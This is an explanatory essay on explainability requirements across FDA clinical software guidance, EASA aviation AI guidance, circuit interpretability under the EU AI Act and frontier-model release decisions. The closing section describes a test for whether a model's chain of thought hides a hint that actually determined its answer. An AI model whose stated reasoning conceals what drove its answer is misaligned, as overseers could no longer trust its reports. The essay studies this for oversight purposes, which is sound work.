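In the United States, the ability of clinicians to check a recommendation helps to decide whether the government regulates the software at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

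1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

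The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, listing the inputs the software needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The output should alert the user to anything unusual about the patient's record, such as missing values. The guidance applies to software of any complexity, whether or not it is proprietary.

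The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The previous guidance (2022) placed this limit under the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the move leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and it is still unclear when a decision counts as time-critical.

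*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives examples of how the agency treats such software. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software fails the fourth criterion if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device.

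The JAMA study's models analysed X-rays, so they would have counted as medical devices whatever explanation came with them. A similar model that used only symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could avoid regulation as a device, provided the decision was not urgent. Its developer would have to rely on the clinician's ability to review the recommendation, which the study's participants failed to do with heat maps.

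Many of the FDA's examples of unregulated software allow the kind of check Fok and Weld describe. A program that warns of an interaction between two drugs can link to the official label, and one that applies a treatment guideline can show which of the patient's values met which condition. A doctor can confirm either in a minute. But a summary of a learned risk model's training data and validation results does not let her check an individual patient's score. The summary may still help her decide when to trust the model, for instance if it shows that the developers tested it on very few people over 80.

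The time limit fits the verification argument, because a check helps only someone who has time to make it. The guidance cites a single 2004 conference paper for its claim that urgency increases over-reliance. But the JAMA participants followed the biased models in an online survey, with no patient waiting, so having enough time does not ensure an independent review.

The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, whereas the trials measured what clinicians did. The FDA says only that developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". To run one, a developer could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with correct ones and report how often clinicians accept each kind, with and without the explanation. If clinicians accept the wrong ones about as often as the correct ones, they are relying primarily on the software, however complete its documentation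 is.

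## Aviation: one explanation for the certifier, another for the crew

The FDA assumes that a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to review a recommendation. Pilots and air traffic controllers often work under the same time pressure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, has written guidance on what information a machine-learning system should give pilots and controllers. The guidance defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing.

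EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability because different people need different levels of detail at different times. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and controllers. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authority that certifies it and the investigators who examine accidents.

### Guidance on the way to becoming law

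The guidance is Issue 2 of a non-binding concept paper that EASA published in March 2024 to help companies prepare for approval. Formal rulemaking followed on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's status paper for a September 2026 conference does not list a second proposal among its recent work (EASA, 2026).

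EASA published a draft of Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. The draft covers additional AI techniques, and systems that operate with a remote user or no user, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In September, Issue 2 was still the latest version that was not a draft.

### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA expects the developer to list everyone other than the end user who will need explanations, along with their roles, expertise and needs. The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs and help to find remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour. They may cover the whole model or a single output. For networks that process images, EASA's examples of whole-model explanations include pictures of the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network. Its examples for single outputs include saliency maps and local approximations,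 the family that includes LIME.

EASA calls these examples illustrative and does not explain how to test them, for instance by randomising the model's weights. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticises EASA's framework as a whole for setting objectives when no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

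EASA also requires the developer to provide learning assurance before explanations. This assurance is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Without it, EASA considers explainability impractical.

Investigators need records as well as explanations. EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data:

- The airline or other operator monitors whether its staff use the system safely.
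- The developer looks for unexpected behaviour and for gradual changes in the inputs.
- Official investigators reconstruct an accident in order to prevent another one.

Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue while the system operates. After an accident, investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find unexpected behaviour and identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash and hold data for long periods without power. If the developer has also kept the exact version of the model, investigators can rerun it on the recorded inputs, change one of them and see whether the output would have been different.

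### Explanations for the crew

EASA's demands on an operational explanation are more specific.

| Aspect | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| Form | A clear and unambiguous explanation that the user can understand in the context of the task |
| Content | Enough to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate, such as its goal, the factors considered and their weights, the data sources and any trade-off between cost and risk |
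| Level of detail | An amount that suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system |
| Timing | Information before an action that affects the conduct of the flight, and further details on request |
| Workload | A concise explanation when time is short, with more detail when the user has little else to do |
| Operating limits | A timely warning of unsafe operating conditions, with training and procedures for responding to it |
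| Validity | A valid explanation for each output relevant to the user's task |

EASA sees no benefit in explaining a system's decision as it happens during an emergency. The explanation can come afterwards, and until then the pilot relies on what she learned about the system in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

EASA suggests ways to meet the demands on content, detail and timing, but says only that the developer should ensure validity. This is a serious gap, because an explanation can be short, clear and well timed and still give the wrong reason.

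The link EASA draws between detail and trust is also questionable. It expects a user who trusts the system to accept less detail, while one with little trust may ask for more. But the trusting user is more likely to miss an error, and clinicians followed biased models even when heat maps revealed the bias. EASA recognises that an explanation should not always increase trust, for example when it warns of a malfunction.

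### How the demands change with autonomy

EASA sorts systems into levels by how much authority they have. The examples in the table are its own.

| Level | Example | Explanation during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augments what the user perceives | A display that improves the detection of other aircraft | Nothing beyond the existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B: helps the user to decide | An assistant that recommends where to divert | Enough to support the user's decision |
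| 2A: performs assigned tasks under the user's oversight | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for its approach | Feedback on the system's decisions and actions |
| 2B: works jointly with the user towards a shared goal | A virtual co-pilot for flights with a single pilot | Reasons that the user can discuss and dispute |
| 3A: acts independently, but the user can override it | A person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
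| 3B: acts without a user | A fully autonomous flight | None, since there is no end user |

The demands on the operational explanation grow with the system's authority until level 3B, where they disappear. Certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, and EASA expects the depth of these explanations to depend mainly on criticality, meaning how serious the consequences of a failure would be.

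EASA also limits what it will approve at first according to how serious a failure could be. Aircraft developers assign each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept no model trained on labelled examples at level A or B, and it does not let developers lower the level of a component that contains a learned model. The draft of Issue 3 may relax the rule against lowering levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, reports that a system that makes flying safer overall could have its level lowered by one, though never where a failure would be catastrophic.

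### One diversion, two explanations

The diversion assistant at level 1B shows how the two sets of demands differ. On a hypothetical airliner flight, a storm has closed the destination. Airport A is 20 minutes away and airport B is 35 minutes away, and the assistant recommends B.

The captain first sees a one-line reason, too much crosswind at A. If she asks for more, the assistant adds that the forecast crosswind is 36 knots and the aircraft's limit is 33, and it names the forecast it used. It also estimates that the aircraft will land at B with 2.9 tonnes of fuel, above the required minimum of 2.2. She can confirm the wind from the forecast and the fuel from the flight computer. This is the kind of explanation Fok and Weld found useful, because it lets her check the answer. To see why the assistant passed over airport C, though, she would need the same figures for all three airports.

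The certifier has to know how the assistant will behave on thousands of flights. The developers trained it on past diversions, in which the airline had usually chosen airports where it employs its own mechanics. An analyst takes 1,000 test flights, changes only the entry for mechanics and reruns the model. The recommendation changes on 180 flights, 25 of which are medical emergencies, where a short flight matters far more than a mechanic. No captain could have discovered this from one screen. The crosswind at A was too strong on the captain's flight, so the explanation would have looked sound even if the entry for mechanics had determined the recommendation.

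The assistant also needs a defined operating domain, the set of conditions in which its developers guarantee its performance. Suppose the domain covers European flights with both engines running and crosswinds of up to 40 knots. If an engine fails, the assistant should warn the captain that its recommendation is no longer reliable, and she should have been trained in a procedure for choosing an airport without it. EASA wants the system to monitor the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. For example, if the airline moved half its flights to the Arctic for the winter, each flight might stay within the limits while the mix differed greatly from the training data.

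EASA also expects the system to indicate a confidence level for its output. The captain could use this to decide when to compare the airports herself, provided the developers have checked that recommendations marked 90 per cent certain are right about nine times in ten.

### Limiting a system without explaining it

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet the agency's objectives. They must then reduce the remaining risk by other means, most of which do not require anyone to understand how the model reaches its output.

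The operating domain is the starting point, because it determines which data the developers must collect and which conditions they must test. Testing can then establish a failure rate, but only down to a point. If a system fails at random λ times per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, the developers therefore need about

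T = 3 / λ

hours without a failure. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, which takes 300,000 hours of testing. For a catastrophic failure it is one in a billion, which takes 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. Banks can test a credit model on outcomes because defaults are common, whereas catastrophic failures have to be far too rare to count.

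Formal verification replaces the test flights with a mathematical proof. Many neural networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Take a tiny network with two such units:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Proving that y never exceeds 1 for the infinitely many values of x between 0 and 3 takes only two cases. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is larger, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. But every unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units may have 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

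In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a program that avoids examining most of these cases. They applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. The original system used a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers had compressed into 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The team proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of the inputs. The program found a counterexample to another desired property and ran out of time on some others.

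The proof did not require anyone to explain why the network advises a right turn. However, it covers only the network's advice and does not establish that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. That also depends on the sensors, how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other aircraft does. A network can satisfy every listed property and still give bad advice in a situation that no property covers. Rounding errors can also make the installed program's outputs differ slightly from those of the network in the proof.

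The method works best when engineers can state the desired behaviour in terms of the inputs. They can do this when the inputs are distances and angles. It is much harder for visual landing guidance, another of EASA's use cases, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a runway.

A developer can also add a monitor, a conventional program that checks the learned system while it runs. In a notice, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) refers to safety monitors built with traditional techniques to "bound the overall system behaviour". For visual landing guidance, a monitor could compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with the satellite position and abandon the landing if they differ by more than a set distance. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000, an undetected error occurs about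 once in a million hours. The monitor's miss rate must be measured in situations where the network fails, because the monitor may also work badly in them.

The monitor needs a safe alternative to switch to. An aircraft that abandons a landing can usually climb away, but if the monitor hands control to a pilot who has only been watching, she needs to know at once what is wrong. For the diversion assistant, a monitor could reject any airport with too short a runway, too much crosswind or too little fuel remaining on arrival. It would not have detected the preference for airports with mechanics, because those airports all passed those checks.

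The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has set out its approach in less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles and planned work, but no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives for crew explanations. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses, work within existing safety requirements and draw on industry standards. It also warns against describing AI as if it were human. EASA avoids some human terms too, referring to a machine's "situation representation" instead of its awareness, but it expects AI systems to become "teammates" and calls for those at level 2B to negotiate with their users.

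The FAA separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. The Military Aviation Authority likewise expects significant certification problems with systems that adapt while they operate. A proof or a set of test flights applies to one version of a model, so neither would cover a system that had since retrained itself.

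## A circuit filed as technical documentation

Limits and monitors can make a learned system safer without explaining it. To explain it, a developer can look for a circuit, the set of parts in the network that produces a behaviour. The developer could then describe the circuit in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The regulator would have to judge whether a second competent analyst would have described the network in a compatible way.

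### What Annex IV asks for

The provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, must prepare the documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Authorities use it to check compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of *Article 11*. This obligation starts in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) covers the design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. Point 2(e) covers an assessment of human oversight, including "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by operators. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, quotes both phrases from the text as amended in July 2026 and tests whether circuits are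 reliable enough to file under these points.

Neither point mentions circuits. A provider could describe the general logic by writing that its model predicts the next word from the words before it, but this is true of nearly every language model and would tell the authority little about this one. An account of the internal mechanism could be far more specific, but Annex IV has no test for whether such an account is correct. Point 2(g) requires dated and signed test reports, but the metrics it lists concern the system's performance and possible discrimination.

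Suppose a provider files this statement: "To decide who receives something, the model finds the name that appears twice and picks the other one." Researchers have studied this behaviour in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and found that the model rated the correct name above the other one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a lower accuracy, about 80 per cent, when the correct name must be the model's top prediction for the next word.

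### Evidence from a probe

GPT-2 small processes text in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and a block of neurons that works on each word separately. The numbers these parts produce for a particular text are called activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact about a text from a model's activations. In a hypothetical example, an analyst runs 2,000 sentences through the model and records the activations of layer 6 at the last word of each. She trains a probe on 1,500 of them to predict whether the repeated name is the first or the second in the sentence. The probe is right on 97 per cent of the other 500, which is good observational evidence that layer 6 contains this information.

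The probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Suppose that two activations, a and b, are both 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, and that the model's preference for Mary is

3a + 0b

A probe that reads b will be right every time, but changing b has no effect on the answer. The lender's model in the earlier example also ignored years with the employer, although they were closely related to income. In a real network, b might be left over from an earlier step or help with something else, such as the grammar of the next sentence. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from the names, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's computation more than the model's.

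To find out whether the model uses the information, the analyst has to change that information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, likewise separates methods that read an internal state from methods that change it.

### Patching an internal state

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the analyst replaces a part's activations with zeros or with their average. Activation patching replaces them with the values that the same part produced for a different text. The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* looks like this for the drink sentence:

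1. Choose two sentences that differ in one respect. The original ends "John gave a drink to" and the altered one ends "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer changes from Mary to John.
2. Choose a part of the model, such as one attention head at the last word.
3. Run the altered sentence and save the head's activations.
4. Run the original sentence, but overwrite the head's activations with the saved ones.
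5. Compare the answer with the one from the ordinary run.
6. Repeat this for other parts, and in the opposite direction.

The usual measure of the answer is the logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. For this sentence,

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A difference of 3.5 makes Mary about 33 times as probable as John (e^3.5 ≈ 33). Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56. The table gives invented results for one head.

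| Run | Logit of Mary | Logit of John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 14.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Altered sentence | 10.5 | 14.0 | −3.5 |
| Original, with the head's state from the altered sentence | 12.4 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Altered, with the head's state from the original sentence | 10.9 | 13.7 | −2.8 |

The answers in the two ordinary runs differ by 7 points. Overwriting the head in the original run moves the answer by 2.8 points, or 40 per cent of that difference, but doing so in the altered run moves it by only 0.7 points, or 10 per cent. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching the original run tests whether the head is necessary for the right answer, and patching the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The results can differ if the head works only in combination with another head. Disturbing either head then breaks the combination, but repairing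 only one does not restore it because the other is still wrong. A provider could make the head look four times as important by reporting only the first result instead of only the second.

The result also depends on how the two sentences differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from an Italian version shows where the model tracks the language, whereas patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. In the drink example, both sentences need a name as the next word, so the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that determine that a name comes next.

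### Misleading interventions

A logit difference can improve for the wrong reason. Suppose a patch to the altered run damages the model, lowering John's logit from 14.0 to 10.5 and leaving Mary's at 10.5. The difference rises from −3.5 to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery, even though Mary's logit has not risen. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

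Ablation can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Later parts of the network may depend on an activation's usual value, which may be far from zero, even if the activation carries no information about the text. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a clear case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to new questions. From these results alone, a reader might conclude that the selected neurons store knowledge about capitals.

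Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical variation of 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The model needed this steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal contained anything about Paris or Stockholm. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, so a provider should also have to report a comparison with activations from similar inputs.

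Patching replaces a part's activations with values the part really produces, rather than with zeros. It may still combine those values with activations elsewhere in the network that never occur with them, much as the interventional Shapley value combines short service with high incomes.

Backup components can cause the opposite mistake, making an important part look unimportant. Wang and colleagues identified attention heads, which they call name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled all these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6 when an analyst removes it.

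### From single heads to a circuit

Wang and colleagues combined many such experiments to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name appears twice, others steer the name movers away from that name, and the name movers copy the remaining name. The provider's statement describes this mechanism.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with averages. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came closer to the full model, so this test alone could not show that the larger circuit was the better explanation.

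They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random. But when they searched for the heads that would make the gap largest, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. The circuit therefore leaves out parts that the model can use.

The most useful result for an authority may be a prediction about behaviour. If the model works by selecting the name that appears only once, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short remark about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added another mention of John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. Anybody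 who can run the model can check this. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could have found the weakness without the circuit.

They did most of this work by hand, but software can now do much of the searching. It treats the model as a network of connections, called edges, and looks for a small set that is enough to perform the task. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. One widely used program, ACDC, tries removing each edge and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Faster programs estimate each edge's effect from gradients.

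All of these programs require choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six for ablation alone, including whether to remove whole heads or single edges, what to put in their place, and whether to make the replacement at every word. No two of the published circuit studies it compares make the same six choices. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the search programs.

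### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale proposes a way to measure how much these choices matter to an authority. The provider lists all the analyses that a competent analyst could defend, runs them, and uses a fixed program to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement for the file. The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements:

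F = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. The modal share π* is the share of analyses that lead to the commonest statement. Mahale calls a statement fit to file if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement that the authority will tolerate.

Suppose that five analysts examine the same model. Three conclude that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers, and two that it depends mainly on late ones. The flip rate is

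F = 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.6

and the modal share is 3/5, also 0.6. With α = 0.2 the authority requires a modal share of at least 0.8, so the provider may not file the statement.

| Split among five analysts | Flip rate | Modal share | Fit to file at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 4 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

The criterion is fairly lenient. A statement passes on a four-to-one split, even though two analysts picked at random would disagree 40 per cent of the time.

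### One model and thousands of analyses

Mahale applied the method to GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary task. Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the type of ablation, the altered sentences, the performance measure, the cut-off for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale published the plan and the thresholds for success before the main experiment. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the cut-off, and the other 7,561 each produced a statement.

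The statements described which layers dominated the circuit and whether it had few or many components. Nine different statements appeared, and 73.2 per cent of pairs of analyses produced different ones. The most common, "early layers, many components", accounted for 41.1 per cent of the analyses, far below the 80 per cent that even the most lenient of Mahale's tolerances requires. The second most common, "late layers, few components", accounted for 28.5 per cent. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4 per cent of the edges found in either.

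An authority might hope to solve the problem by prescribing one of the settings.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same form of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Prescribing the measure of performance reduces disagreement most, but well over half of the pairs still disagree. The last row is the most favourable to the provider. It compares only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers dominate, but the statements still differ in more than a quarter of pairs.

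The 27.1 per cent also gives some support to circuit discovery, because random sets of edges of the same sizes would have led to different statements in 38.2 per cent of pairs. The search programs therefore find something real about the model, but their results vary too much to meet the criterion.

### Limits of the study

*Explanation Multiplicity* is a preprint by a single author about one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size with a different design, but had not yet run it. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and these were spread very unevenly across the four measures of performance, so one measure accounts for 52 per cent of the remaining results.

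Many of the circuits were also so poor that a competent analyst would probably have rejected them before writing a statement. A third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Poor circuits do not explain all the disagreement, though, because circuits with 2,000 edges led to different statements in 57 per cent of pairs.

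The statements are also cruder than those in a real filing would be. Mahale regards "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory. But in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, heads in the final layers copy a name, and heads in earlier layers determine which one. Two analysts could agree on this mechanism and still disagree about which layers dominate. The study did not test whether analysts would agree on the provider's own statement that the model picks the name that appears only once. Testing this would require turning thousands of circuits into descriptions of what each component does, which is much harder to automate than counting layers.

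One weakness of the criterion is that the provider decides which analyses to list. Mahale requires a published source for each option, but a provider could still be selective. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, so a provider that listed only those would have a modal share of 1. But random sets of that size would also have produced a single statement, because they touch almost every component of the model. An authority should therefore also require the modal share for random circuits of the same size, and reject a statement that would have passed whatever the model had learned.

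### Different circuits and the same computation

One reply is that the choice of circuit may not matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. Given a text such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The circuits extracted from texts with rare words were larger than those from texts with common words and used different edges.

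Circuits found on one group of words generally worked on the others too, which suggests that the models do not use a different mechanism to copy rare words. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. Two analysts who file different lists of edges may therefore have found the same computation. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

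Mahale tested this reply on the GPT-2 circuits by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of the sentences, roughly what chance would produce. For example, two circuits that are each right 70 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.015, so these circuits were not interchangeable.

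The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search program and varied the words, whereas Mahale also varied the program and its settings. Analysts may find equivalent circuits when they follow the same procedure, even if they do not when their procedures differ. An authority could therefore benefit from prescribing a complete procedure, but it would also have to show that the procedure gives the right answer.

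Other research suggests that there may be no single correct circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for the John-and-Mary task, penalising the search program for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges switched off. Switching off only the edges of one circuit reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent. Each circuit therefore passed a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity, and a provider could have filed either.

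The penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap. In 20 searches without it, which differed only in their random starting points, only 20 of the 6,560 edges found in any circuit appeared in all of them. The program may be finding edges that can do the task but that the full model doesn't rely on. The model loses accuracy when those edges are removed, which suggests that it does rely on them, but removing a thousand edges at once may also damage it in other ways. Chen and colleagues still consider a circuit meaningful as one valid account of how the model does the task, but they think researchers should stop presenting it as the only one.

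*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be checked. Each explanation states where in the network a computation happens and what the computation is. The paper found several incompatible answers to both questions, all of which met the field's usual criteria, so the evidence did not single out one explanation, as with the asthma figures.

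### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. The largest model in the study by Makou and colleagues has 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns.

Yavuz describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. The model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

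Yavuz examined these questions in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer "Scar", a model must first identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across a set of such two-step questions, this made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, whereas patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

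Yavuz then tested all 4,096 possible subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large preferences after seeing some of the data, so the difference needs confirmation. If it holds, an authority should ask how large the model's preference was before accepting that a particular group of neurons is indispensable.

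*CircuitKIT* offers software for finding and testing circuits in models with several billion parameters, which should make it easier to repeat Mahale's study on larger models. A larger model has more components, so analysts have more ways to disagree, but Mahale notes that the flip rate could either rise or fall with model size.

### Writing a circuit into the file

A provider can still usefully file a circuit under point 2(b) if it also files the evidence for that circuit. The authority needs to know which settings the provider tried, how often they led to the same statement, and how the circuit compares with random circuits of the same size. It also needs to know exactly what the provider switched off, because Makou and colleagues found that a circuit can appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate if the test keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only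 the connections the search selected.

The provider should also derive predictions from the circuit and test them on the complete model. One such prediction might be that the model will make more mistakes if the text mentions the recipient twice. An authority can check this without repeating the search or choosing between two lists of edges. The provider could include the results in the signed test reports under point 2(g). If the prediction fails, the authority has good reason to reject the account, even if many analysts agreed on it. If it succeeds, the authority has learned about a weakness of the system, though another circuit might have led to the same prediction.

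Point 2(e) concerns the operator, who has little use for the circuit itself or for knowing which attention heads cause a mistake. Suppose a bank clerk uses the system to identify the recipient of a payment from a customer's letter. She needs a warning that the system may name the wrong person when the letter mentions the recipient more than once, so that she can check the name herself.

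## Language models: explanations in release decisions

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether to release their most capable language models, known as frontier models. They usually accompany each one with a system card, a report on its abilities, faults and safeguards. These reports now use two kinds of explanation: the chain of thought that the model writes before its answer, and findings about its internal states. Operators such as American banks, whose guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, also depend on these reports.

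Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) suggest a demanding standard for such explanations in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call an insight into a model actionable if it leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An explanation meets this standard if it leads a developer to hold back a model it would otherwise have released, or to release one it would otherwise have held back. In the release decisions that OpenAI has explained publicly in 2026, most of the reported evidence came from observing the models' behavior.

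### The hint test

A chain of thought looks like an explanation that anybody can read. It is a faithful one only if it includes whatever determined the answer, and researchers can test this by supplying one of the causes themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
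3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

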